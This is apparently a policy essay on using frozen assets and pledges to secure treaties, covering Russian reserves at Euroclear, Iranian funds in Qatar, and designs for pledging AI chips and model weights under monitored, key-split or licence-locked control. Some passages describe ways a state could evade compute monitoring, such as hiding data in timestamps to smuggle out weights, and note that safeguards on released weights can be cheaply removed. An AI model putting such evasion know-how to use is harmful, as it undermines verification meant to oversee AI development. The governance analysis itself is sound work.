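Russia kept part of its central bank's reserves in Europe because this was a convenient way to hold euros. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and its allies froze about €300 billion of these reserves. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments around the world. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, told the Belgian newspaper Le Soir that the company holds about €200 billion of it, which is more than 80% of its balance sheet, according to Kommersant's summary of the interview, *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026).

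The freeze on Russia's reserves punished it, but the prospect of a freeze probably could not have deterred the invasion. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2022 that nobody predicting Western sanctions had imagined this one. Unlike a state that pledges money, a state that holds reserves abroad may not realize it could lose them until it is too late to change its plans.

As Russia's bonds mature, they turn into cash that Euroclear cannot pay out, so it invests the money. Kommersant reports that Euroclear earned €3.6 billion this way between January and September 2026, an annual return of about 2.4%. The European Union holds that these earnings do not belong to Russia. Since 2024 it has taken most of the profit for Ukraine, mainly to repay a $50 billion loan from the Group of Seven.

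Using the €200 billion itself has been much harder. In 2025 the Commission proposed a "reparations loan", in which Euroclear would lend Russia's cash to the European Union, and the Union would lend it on to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid for the damage it had done. Russia would keep its legal claim on Euroclear, so the Commission could say it was not confiscating anything. An American peace plan that November would instead have put $100 billion of the frozen money into rebuilding Ukraine under American leadership and given the United States half of the profits.

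Belgium opposed the reparations loan. Its prime minister, Bart De Wever, worried that a court or a peace settlement might force Euroclear to return the money at short notice after it had gone to Ukraine. The sum is nearly a third of Belgium's annual output. He wanted other EU members to share the risk without a fixed limit, and other countries that held Russian assets to use theirs too. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow, where a judgment could cost Euroclear's clients the assets they have in Russia.

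In December 2025 the European Union's leaders shelved the loan and agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets instead. But they made the freeze indefinite. Until then, all the members had to agree to renew it every six months, so a single government could have released the money by refusing.

The argument resumed in 2026. Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026) discusses whether moving the money to an EU-level custodian might win Belgium over. This would presumably spread the legal risk, Belgium's main complaint. It would not make the holder more neutral, because the European Union is one of Ukraine's main backers and would benefit from having the money to spend.

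Urbain opposes both confiscation and a forced transfer. She says Euroclear could not survive either, however much capital it had. If the European Union moved the assets without cancelling the matching debt, Euroclear would still owe Russia's central bank about €200 billion but would no longer have the money to pay it. Its shareholders, who include the Belgian state, would have to help first, so Belgian taxpayers might have to pay. She also says that international investors have begun to doubt the European Union's respect for the rule of law and may move their deposits elsewhere. Euroclear has an interest in saying this because it earns its income from such deposits, but that business also puts it in a good position to hear what investors think. By mid-November 2026 the money was still in Brussels.

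### Iran's money in Qatar

The United States has used Iranian money for bargaining several times since the embassy crisis. Before the revolution of 1979, Iran had paid for American weapons that it never received, and the United States kept $400 million of that money for more than three decades. In January 2016 it agreed to return the $400 million with about $1.3 billion in interest. According to USIP, the State Department later acknowledged that it had held back the $400 million in cash until a plane carrying freed American prisoners had left Iran. The delay made the money a guarantee of the prisoners' release, though President Obama denied that it was a ransom.

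South Korea owed Iran about $6 billion for oil, but American sanctions kept the money in Korean banks. In September 2023 the United States allowed the money to move to Qatar so that Iran could use it to buy food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. As part of the deal, Iran freed five Americans and the United States freed five Iranians. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel the following month, the United States and Qatar agreed not to let Iran use the money.

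After releasing the prisoners, Iran could not take back its side of the bargain, but the United States still could because each purchase needed its cooperation. In 1981, Algeria's certificate had released the money, leaving Washington nothing to approve. American officials warned in 2023 that they might block the money again, and many Americans thought it would be outrageous if they didn't. But there was no rule set in advance for what Iran had to do, or avoid doing, to keep its access.

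The $6 billion came up again in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end their war. The Jerusalem Post's *US, Qatar work to release billions to Iran for humanitarian goods* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran's central bank could use the money to buy humanitarian goods. Iran had not yet agreed to the plan and wanted $24 billion of its frozen money at once. President Trump said of the funds, "it isn't our money, it is their money, and we froze it."

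The two sides then gave different accounts of what they had agreed. On 23 June Iran announced a deal to release $12 billion, according to The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026). American officials did not confirm the deal, and suggested that Iran should spend the money on American goods. Six days later Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, spoke of $6 billion from Qatar, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Says $6B Frozen Assets in Qatar to Be Released* (2026). Fighting resumed soon afterwards, and it is unclear how much of the money, if any, Iran had been able to spend by then. At the start of December the two governments were still deadlocked over Iran's uranium.

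One American official told the Journal that the money would remain available for as long as Iran took part in negotiations. This is a poor condition because it is hard to say what counts as taking part, and under this plan the United States would decide. Iran might, for example, reject an American proposal and ask for another meeting.

Qatar is a third party, but it does not seem very independent of the United States. It hosts a large American air base, and its banks need access to dollars. Even an honest escrow agent in that position may find it almost impossible to make a payment that the United States opposes.

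### Consent, neutrality and rules for return

| Money | Did the owner agree to put it at risk? | How neutral is the holder? | Did the parties fix rules for its return beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers security account | Yes, though the money was frozen at the time | Neutral: a Dutch bank acting for Algeria, with a mixed tribunal deciding the claims | Yes |
| Mexico's oil receipts | Yes, in return for a loan | Not neutral: the lender's central bank | Yes |
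| Euro-area deposits | Yes, by accepting the treaty | Partly: the Union, whose other members also judge the case | Yes, but no deposit has tested them |
| Russian reserves at Euroclear | No, only to ordinary custody | Not neutral: a private company under the law of Ukraine's supporters | No, and the European Union has changed them since |
| Iranian funds in Qatar | Only to limits on spending | A third party that depends on the United States | Partly, but the United States could suspend access |

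The holder's neutrality seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The United States was the lender, and its own central bank held Mexico's oil money and passed it on as agreed. The two countries had a valuable relationship to protect, so the United States would have lost far more than it gained by keeping the money. The same arrangement would have been reckless between enemies. Iran and the United States needed Algeria and the Netherlands because neither expected much from the other in the future.

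Fixed rules for return look more important, at least in these few cases. In both arrangements where the parties had specified in writing exactly when money would move, and it did move, the holders followed the rules. With the frozen funds, each political change brought new conditions. This may partly be because states agree on clear rules when they already mean to keep them, but that explanation fits Mexico better than Iran in 1981.

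The accepted arrangements all secured debts, not promises about war or weapons. A state that defaulted could gain no more than it owed, and a court could determine that amount in dollars. The gain from breaking an arms agreement has no such limit. The frozen Russian money does concern a war, but Russia had never pledged it.

### Should governments use frozen reserves?

Those who want to give Russia's reserves to Ukraine argue that an aggressor should pay for the damage it causes. The World Bank and its partners have estimated that rebuilding Ukraine will cost more than $500 billion, and if Russia does not pay, Ukrainians and European taxpayers will have to. Supporters also argue that using the money would warn any state planning an invasion that it could permanently lose reserves it might otherwise expect to get back in a peace settlement.

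International law gives some support to states that freeze another state's money. A state may suspend certain obligations towards a wrongdoer to make it stop, provided that it can later undo the measure. A freeze fits this rule fairly well, although lawyers disagree about whether countries that Russia did not attack may rely on it. Confiscation is hard to justify under the same rule because it can't easily be undone once the money is spent.

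Critics reply that every government with money in Europe will learn the same lesson, even those with no intention of invading anyone. Those that fear a quarrel with the West will move their reserves out of its reach. If they do, each freeze will weaken the threat of another. Suppose a government has 300 in reserves that its rivals could freeze. If it brings two-thirds of that home after seeing what happened to Russia, a freeze will cost it only 100.

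There is some evidence that freezing Russia's reserves has made other states warier of holding Western currencies, as critics warned. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average over the previous decade, and gold in a country's own vaults is hard for anyone else to freeze. But states keep money abroad because they trade abroad, and there are few alternatives to the dollar, the euro and the currencies of America's other allies. Russia had moved much of its money out of dollars after earlier American sanctions, yet still left about half of its reserves where Western governments could freeze them. The euro's share of the world's reserves stayed at about 20% in the first years after the freeze. So far the effect seems to be real but smaller than the critics predicted, though confiscation could frighten investors more than the freeze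 has.

The same lesson could deter states from giving pledges. A government considering a deposit in Brussels or New York will ask whether the host might keep the money over some other quarrel, as Vattel warned could happen with hostages. This fear is reasonable. In 2016 the US Supreme Court upheld a law, passed by Congress while the case was under way, that let victims of terrorism collect about $1.75 billion from bonds that Iran's central bank held through a New York account. The immunity of the Dutch account was meant to prevent such seizures, and a state that puts up money should insist on similar immunity, preferably in a country that is not a party to the dispute.

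### Turning frozen money into a pledge

The Algiers Accords show that a freeze can end with the owner agreeing to leave part of the money as security. A peace settlement over Ukraine might treat some of Russia's frozen reserves the same way. Russia would agree to leave, say, €100 billion with a neutral custodian and get back €10 billion for each year it did not attack. Russia might find these terms easier to accept because it would not have to raise new money.

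Such a pledge would deter Russia only if Russia expected to get the money back for good behaviour. If it thought there was a 25% chance that the custodian would return the €100 billion, its expected loss from attacking would be only €25 billion. After years of hearing Europeans discuss how to spend the money, Russia might well put the chance that low. The custodian would also have to return large sums to a government that had not compensated Ukraine, over the objections of Ukraine and probably of many European voters.

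European governments therefore have to choose how to use each euro of frozen Russian money. If they give it to Ukraine to repair damage from this war, they cannot also promise to return it to Russia in exchange for not starting another.

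## Computing power and model weights as pledges: the technical designs

A state can keep using pledged chips remotely, whereas it usually loses the use of pledged money or uranium. It could therefore leave chips in foreign hands for years and lose little unless it broke its promise. No state has yet pledged compute or model weights to secure a treaty, so the evidence consists of designs on paper and what has happened to ordinary data centres abroad.

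### Who controls the building, the power and the keys

One design is a neutral data centre that both rival states can inspect and monitor but neither runs. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would put it in a country not closely aligned with either side. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both rivals agreed. The centre would mainly be used to check compliance. A state would bring in confidential records of its computing, and software that both sides had examined would test the records without revealing them to the other side.

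States could also do some of their ordinary AI work in the building, and a state that left the agreement would lose the chips it had placed there. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could raise the amount gradually and at the same pace, so that they keep reassuring each other as the agreement becomes more robust.

Lockstep could mean pledging equal amounts of compute or equal shares of it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI compute in 2025 and China about 15%. If these shares are treated as 75 and 15 units, a pledge of 10 units each would put 13% of US compute and 67% of China's at risk. If each country instead pledged a fifth of its compute, the United States would risk 15 units and China 3. If the United States then cheated and lost its pledge, and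 China got its own chips back, the United States would still have 60 units to China's 15. To end up with no more than China after a breach, the United States would have to pledge at least 80% of its compute.

Harack and colleagues expect that each rival might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device in the building that can store data, in case an attacker tried to steal its secrets. That right makes sense in a building that only checks compliance. But if the building also holds pledged chips, a state about to break its promise could use the right to destroy its rival's chips along with its own. A safer rule would let each side erase its own data but leave any decision to destroy chips to the neutral institution.

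Patell and Guest describe a simpler design, in which the United States would house a large number of chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and use them remotely. The host would control the building and the electricity, so it could stop the chips within seconds and then seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest leave open who would hold the encryption keys. If only the United States held the keys, a host that seized the chips would get the hardware but not the models stored on it.

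Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a tentative plan for several democracies to build very powerful AI together. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, in case the United States tried to take over the data centres once the AI was ready. The chips in the United States would thus serve as a pledge that the other members could disable but not seize.

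A state could also keep all its chips at home and pledge its ability to run them. Harack and colleagues describe chips that work only with a valid licence. If the giver's rival issues the licences, a giver that leaves the agreement keeps its chips but can no longer use them. The giver could probably bypass a simple lock on a rack of chips, but a well-designed lock inside each chip might be extremely difficult to defeat. However, the rival could stop issuing licences during an unrelated quarrel. Two states might accept this risk if each licensed the other's chips.

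| Design | Building | Power | Network | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral data centre | A neutral institution, with both rivals inspecting | The host country's grid | Traffic passes only if both rivals agree | Each rival has its own, and reading the output can require both |
| Chips housed abroad | The host country | The host country | The giver's link runs through the host's territory | Not settled |
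| Joint project of democracies | The founding members, with half of the sites in the United States | Every founding member has access to kill switches | The project | Split among the founding members |
| Licensed chips at home | The giver | The giver | The giver | The rival, or a group of states, issues the licences |

When the chips are abroad, the host country can seize them by force. Harack and colleagues compare the building that houses them to an embassy, which the visiting country defends but the host could still storm.

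### What the giver does with chips it has pledged

Abecassis and colleagues warn that whoever physically controls a country's compute could steal its data, tamper with its AI models or cut off its access. A cautious government would therefore run only routine work on chips pledged in a foreign data centre and keep its military and most advanced research at home. It would then lose less if the host seized the chips.

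A less cautious government might use the pledged chips to prepare its breach. It could train a powerful model on them, copy the weights home and then abandon the chips, having already got what it most needed from them. A neutral data centre offers better protection than a foreign host that only supplies electricity, because inspectors there could check what the chips were doing and the weights could not leave without the rival's agreement.

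### How a pledged cluster loses value

Chips also lose value faster than most pledges. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the hardware cost of the world's leading compute cluster, about $3 billion in 2025, would grow 1.9-fold each year. Suppose a state pledged a cluster of that size in 2025, and the cost of the same computing capacity falls by 30% a year, a figure invented for this example. The table compares the pledge with the new clusters the state is building at home, assuming it keeps up with the leaders.

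| Year | Cost of replacing the pledged cluster | Cost of the newest cluster at home | Pledge as a share of the newest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 100% |
| 2026 | $2.1 billion | $5.7 billion | 37% |
| 2027 | $1.5 billion | $10.8 billion | 14% |
| 2028 | $1.0 billion | $20.6 billion | 5% |

If the state would gain $2 billion by breaking its promise and would certainly lose the cluster, the pledge would still deter it in 2026 but not in 2027. In practice, the gain would probably rise as the state's AI improved, which is the problem of a giver that outgrows its pledge. To keep the pledge as valuable as its newest cluster, the state would have to send abroad $3.6 billion of new chips in 2026, $6.8 billion in 2027 and $13 billion in 2028.

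The cost of replacement understates the loss, because the state also has less computing power until the new chips are running. Finke estimates that a frontier data centre takes at least four months to build. The wait would be longer if chips were scarce, which would make the pledge a stronger deterrent, but a state with spare chips in a warehouse would hardly have to wait.

A treaty could deal with the ageing of pledged chips by fixing the pledge as a share of all the compute a state owns, so the state would have to send more chips abroad whenever it added more at home. The custodian would then need to know how many chips the state has. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of the rest, and perhaps millions, have no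 known owner. If a state declared a million chips, hid another 500,000 and pledged a fifth of the declared ones, it would be risking only 13% of its compute.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the sort of record-keeping that pledging chips would require. Their draft treaty would track every new AI chip and bring existing ones into monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their plan relies on inspection and does not ask states to pledge chips. But a state can expel inspectors from its territory, and it would have more reason to let them stay if it could also lose chips held abroad.

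### Hosts that would like to keep the chips

AI chips are useful to almost anyone with electricity, so a host may be as tempted to keep them as to keep a cash deposit.

Harack and colleagues suggest reducing the temptation by having a data centre make its hardware unusable once somebody seizes it, much as electronic locks stop unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. The giver would lose as much as before, but the host would gain very little. The disadvantage is that the victim of a real breach could not receive working chips as compensation.

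Another approach is to pledge chips that can run AI models but are poor at training them, so that a host could not use them to build a rival model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers such chips but warns that engineers could probably adapt today's chips specialised for running models to train them as well. Manufacturers would have to design new chips for this kind of pledge.

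The United States is already putting valuable chips within reach of foreign governments, though not as pledges. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. The United States would struggle to escape this leverage because moving data centres is expensive.

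Designers of pledges want this kind of leverage, but a pledge also needs agreed rules. If the United States has not agreed to forfeit these chips if it breaks a promise, they are more like Russia's reserves in Brussels than a bond. The host could still threaten to interfere with them in any dispute.

Brookings also warns that concentrating chips abroad could draw the United States into new commitments to defend them. Such commitments would undermine the chips' value as a pledge, because a host that depends on American forces for protection cannot easily confiscate American property, just as Qatar cannot easily release Iranian money against American wishes.

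### Taking the chips back by court order or by force

A giver may keep legal control over chips it has sent abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws on public information, collected up to late 2024, about 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56%.

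Both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world. If an American company ran the pledged chips, the US government might also be able to order it to ignore the custodian. The custodian should therefore choose an operator outside the giver's reach, which could be difficult because so many experienced operators are American.

Taking the chips back by force would be harder than recovering gold or a hostage. Raiders would need time to remove the many thousands of chips in a large cluster, and the custodian could wreck them in minutes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are small enough to smuggle, as Brookings notes, although some other AI chips are much harder to steal. Instead of removing the chips, the giver could occupy the site and keep the cluster running if it also held the power supply, but a state strong enough to do this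 would probably not need the chips very badly.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that drones directly struck two in the United Arab Emirates and that one landed near the third, in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

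Amazon immediately warned that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain operation again later that month, and Amazon helped customers move their work to other regions, The National's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The last reported strike, in early April, put several zones into what Tom's Hardware calls a "hard down" status. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

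The strikes suggest that a giver could easily lose pledged chips without breaking any promise, although these data centres were not pledges and Iran was not holding them for anyone. A site with a 5% chance of being bombed each year has about a 40% chance of being hit at least once in ten years. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a data centre's physical safety, and that even expensive defences may fail against repeated attacks by cheap drones.

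The parties to a treaty would have to agree on whether the giver must replace chips that an outsider destroys. If it does not have to, it has less to lose from breaking its promise. If it does, any hostile country with drones can raise its costs. Spreading the chips over several countries would reduce the damage from one attack but would require more custodians.

The strikes also show how a large owner can limit its losses. Amazon's customers could move to its other regions instead of waiting for repairs. A state with plenty of compute elsewhere could similarly move its work after losing its pledge.

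Harack and colleagues think that exposure to attack could restrain states. In their example, two rivals agree to train new AI models only in large data centres at known locations, while their military AI runs in smaller data centres, housed in shipping containers at secret locations. If one rival starts to leave the agreement, the other can bomb its training sites, but neither can expect to disarm the other with a surprise attack. This resembles the Cold War logic of leaving cities exposed while protecting missiles. The arrangement relies on a threat of force, so it cannot replace coercion.

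### Weights can be copied

A state that gives a custodian a copy of its weights still has the original. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes weights as files that people can distribute instantly, which makes them more like encryption than centrifuges.

A pledge of weights therefore has to put the giver at risk of something other than losing the file. The custodian could threaten to give its copy to the giver's rivals. Or the parties could make the model unusable without the custodian's help.

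### Giving the weights to rivals after a breach

Under the simplest arrangement, the giver deposits a complete working copy of its best model, and the custodian sends it to the giver's rivals if the giver breaks its promise. The giver then loses some or all of its lead. One advantage over money is that a state stands to lose more the further ahead it is. Releasing the model also compensates the victims and helps them defend themselves.

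The deposited model has to be up to date. If the giver is 12 months ahead of its rival, disclosing its newest model would eliminate its lead in models, while disclosing a nine-month-old copy would gain the rival only three months. The giver would also lose little if similar models were about to become freely available. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some openly released models nearly matched the best private ones in certain abilities after only three months.

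Even an up-to-date copy would not make the two sides equal. In the earlier example, the United States had five times as much compute as China, so it could run five times as many copies of the same model.

The giver might also deposit an inferior model and claim it was its best. Harack and colleagues outline a possible check. Inspectors would send random puzzles that the giver's chips can answer quickly only if they have a particular model loaded, and a neutral data centre with its own copy of the model would verify the answers. Somebody still has to design suitable puzzles, and the test would not reveal a better model on chips the inspectors did not know about.

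The worst problem is that forfeiture would spread a dangerous technology. Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo this training. A rival could remove the safeguards, and thieves could steal the weights from it. If someone then used the model to launch cyberattacks or design a weapon, people in countries outside the dispute might suffer. If the finding of a breach later proved wrong, nobody could take the weights back.

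A responsible custodian might therefore refuse to release the weights, and the giver would know this. In the size condition, the most dangerous models would have the largest $H$ and the smallest $q$. Disclosure as a penalty would also conflict with the purpose of a treaty meant to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

Rivals, however, might be too eager for forfeiture, because they would gain a valuable model if they could persuade the custodian that the giver had cheated. They might also steal the deposit. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a determined attack by a state with strong hacking abilities.

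A milder penalty would let the victim use the model inside a neutral data centre without taking a copy. The giver would lose less, but the custodian would be more willing to act and could reverse a mistaken decision.

### Weights that need both sides' keys

The alternative is to stop the giver from using its own model. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre whose gateway uses two keys, one from each side, to encrypt everything that leaves. If a state trained a model there, it could take home an encrypted copy but could not read it alone. If that state broke its promise, its rival would withhold the second key. In another version, neutral parties hold a third set of keys.

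The giver would lose the use of the model until it trained another. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The giver would also lose time, but it would still have its researchers and what they had learned, so the second attempt might be cheaper.

The rival gains no usable model by withholding its key. If both sides train their best models this way, each can lock the other out, but neither can take the other's model. In this respect the arrangement is like an exchange of royal children. But a rival might still refuse its key even if the giver has kept its promise, either to extract concessions or because it benefits when the giver's AI stops working.

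*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses chips that would encrypt a model's weights during training, so that a state could train it in its own data centre. An international body would hold the decryption keys, or several parties would have to approve a release together. Either arrangement would delay the model's release but not stop its owner from misusing it inside the secure facility.

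*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes how to lock a model by changing a small, carefully chosen set of its weights. The model is useless until someone with the key restores the original values. Because the key is small, a custodian could guard it more easily than a whole model. But a state that locked its own model could secretly keep a copy of the key, so the method would secure a treaty only if the state never saw the original values.

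Even a well-guarded data centre might leak information. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could hide data in the last digits of ordinary outputs, such as timestamps, which inspectors would probably take for noise. A patient state might smuggle out its own model this way.

### Keys split among several holders

Splitting the key spreads out the considerable power that one rival would have if it controlled the whole key. In Forethought's plan, nine founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The United States would have 52% of the votes on ordinary decisions but would need five other founding members to agree to decrypt the weights. Any four members could block decryption.

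If the United States broke its promise, the other eight could also unlock the weights without its help. The United States would then lose both the use of the model and exclusive possession of it, unless it had already taken a readable copy.

Requiring more holders to agree makes the key harder to steal, but it also raises the risk of losing it. Harack and colleagues point out that if five sites each hold a part and all five parts are needed, an attacker can disable the system by destroying one site. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in a crisis, independently of the others. If all five must take part, the system works 59% of the time. If any four are enough, it works 92% of the time, but a giver that wants its model back has to bribe or threaten four holders instead of five.

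Splitting the key protects stored weights better than weights in use, because chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it. American soldiers who seized a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy it from the chips' memory. This is one reason to have kill switches as well as split keys, although the other governments would have to trigger the switches before the soldiers reached the chips.

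Cryptographers can calculate with data that stays encrypted. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a system with three key holders, all of whom must help to decrypt a result. In one test, its result matched that of the ordinary calculation to 11 decimal places. But the test used a small statistical model, and this method is still too slow to be practical for running a large AI model.

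### Models tied to particular machines

Harack and colleagues also suggest tying a model to a single device by surrounding a chip with a material whose tiny irregularities serve as a secret key. The chip uses this key to encrypt the model, and can run it without ever storing a readable copy. After the model is encrypted, the installer blows fuses inside the chip so that nobody can load another model. Anyone who tampers with the enclosure changes the material and destroys the key.

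If a state kept its best model only on such chips and placed them abroad, the weights would be much more like a physical object. The host could deprive the state of the model by disconnecting or destroying the chips. If the host seized the chips, it might be able to run the model but could not copy it.

Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative and do not know whether the enclosure would survive ordinary wear. The fuses would also prevent the giver from ever updating the pledged model, so the chips would become obsolete even faster than ordinary ones. Harack and colleagues also mention scrambling the weights with a random pattern inside the memory that runs them, but think this may be impractical.

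| Form of pledge | What the giver loses after a breach | Does the model spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to rivals | Its lead, if the deposited copy is up to date | Yes, and nobody can reverse it |
| Encryption with both sides' keys | Use of the model until it trains another | No |
| Keys split among several holders | Use of the model, and exclusive possession if enough of the others agree | Only if the others decide to decrypt it |
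| Model tied to machines abroad | Use of the model | No, though the host might run it |

The last three forms fail if the giver has secretly kept a readable copy, which could fit on a few disks. Inspectors can count the chips in a building but cannot prove that no such disk exists elsewhere. A state therefore cannot credibly lock away a model it has already trained at home. It could do so only with a future model that stays inside a monitored data centre from the start of training, and even then the pledge would be worth little if the state had a nearly equal model elsewhere.

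### Money, chip supplies and artefacts

A state could add other assets to make up for these weaknesses. Money is much easier to divide and store, and needs no cooling or defence from drones, but a state that AI has made rich may not mind losing it. Future deliveries of chips may be a better pledge, because they do not age. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The countries where these firms are based could agree to cut off any state that broke the treaty. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that shared export controls would hold if a country later decided to break them. A state with its own chip factories could also leave an agreement gradually by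 making unrestricted chips, although *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that others would have a chance to react. Historical artefacts are probably worth too little to secure more than a minor promise.

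## An AI system as holder and judge of the pledge

An AI enforcer might avoid some of the failings of human custodians. A host country may want to keep the chips it guards, a company such as Euroclear has to obey laws that one side writes, and a mediator may become too afraid to act. The enforcer's job would combine four powers, and a treaty could give an AI some of them without the others.

| Power | What an AI could do | What it could not do alone | Who would have to grant it |
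|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping custody | Hold encryption keys, and watch cameras and seals | Store uranium, gold or chips, which need a building, guards and electricity | The giver, and a host state that agrees to stay out of the building |
| Finding a breach | Compare satellite images, chip records and inspectors' reports with the treaty | Get into places that a state closes to inspectors | All the parties, which would have to supply data and accept the verdict |
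| Carrying out forfeiture | Delete a key, withhold a licence or order a payment | Make a bank obey the order, or move goods across a border | The giver, in advance, and any state whose banks or officials have to act |
| Resisting retaking | Detect intruders and destroy a key before they reach it | Stop soldiers, or restore power that the host cuts off | The host state, and perhaps allies willing to defend it |

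A machine can keep a secret much more easily than it can keep a physical object, so it would best suit pledges that consist of information, such as the key to an encrypted model. But the machine would run on chips in a building, and whoever hosted it could cut the power. Doing so would destroy the pledge if it made the key unrecoverable, and even if the key survived, the machine could not enforce anything while the power was off.

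An AI would help most with finding breaches when there is too much evidence for people to read, such as the activity records of millions of chips. It would have added nothing in 1981, when the trigger for release was an aircraft leaving Tehran.

Giving all four powers to one system would also remove a safeguard. Under the Algiers Accords, a tribunal decided what Iran owed, Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent and a Dutch bank kept the money, so no single institution could take the money on its own. States could copy this by letting an AI judge the evidence while people in another country hold the pledge.

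### Secure processors attached to AI chips

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed design for a machine of this kind in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. They intend this processor to act as a trusted third party, because the major powers would struggle to agree on a human one.

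The processor records how much computing its chip does and signs the record with a secret key. Suppose three groups of chips train a model together, and their processors record 20, 30 and 40 units of computing. The processors can add these up and certify that the training took less than 100 units, without revealing anything else about the model. They can also block any step that would take the total above 100. Opening the case erases the secret key and can also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip.

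This design is useful for pledges because a state can put its chips under a rule for a fixed period that it cannot cut short, and other states can check that it has done so. If states agree to renew these commitments well before they run out, a refusal to renew gives the others some warning.

The other useful feature is an operating licence that expires. Petrie and colleagues explain that a remote stop signal would be unreliable, because the owner of a chip controls what reaches it and could block the signal. But the owner cannot forge a new licence, so the issuer can carry out a forfeiture by letting the current ones expire, which stops the chips. An accident or cyberattack that disabled the issuer would also stop new licences, and would punish states that had done nothing wrong. Chips without a licence could instead be limited to small or pre-approved tasks, though this would be hard to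 build.

The processor can monitor calculations but not what people do with the results. It cannot detect whether a state is looking for weaknesses in software to repair them or to attack through them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a processor inside a drone might not be able to distinguish dropping packages from dropping bombs. Such processors could therefore secure a promise not to train models above a certain size, but not a promise not to attack.

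Someone also has to set the rules. *International Security Applications* suggests that any change should need the signatures of all the states in a small group of major ones. The chips would have to install an update every few months or stop working, so one state could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Letting a majority extend the old rules would prevent this, but if there were only three signatories, two could still coerce the third. If one signature were enough to extend the old rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips.

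The greatest danger is that one state secretly bypasses the restrictions on its own chips. It could then veto any change to the rules while its rivals' chips remained restricted. Partly for this reason, *International Security Applications* concludes that an agreement in which chips only report violations would probably be more stable than one in which chips prevent them. If a state cheated under a reporting-only agreement, its rivals could respond at once because nothing would be restricting their own chips.

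A simple model in the same work shows when cheating would pay. Two blocs have an agreement worth 1 to each. A bloc that cheats starts a race, which ends in catastrophe for both with probability $d$. If there is no catastrophe, the cheat wins with probability $w$ and gains $W$, and losing is worth nothing. Keeping the agreement is better if

$$W(1-d)w < 1.$$

In the model, if winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc should cheat only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. Adding a pledge worth 0.3 that the bloc would be certain to lose by cheating raises the threshold from 56% to about 72%.

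States would also worry that a manufacturer had hidden a weakness in the processors. One remedy is to use two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Another is to thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If 1,000 devices had been doctored, the testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one, but if only ten had been, the chance would be 1%. Sampling is therefore a fair defence against a large secret training run but a poor one against the theft of a model, which might require only one doctored device.

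Petrie and colleagues thought in 2025 that a very secure version could take several years to develop. According to MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements, existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone.)

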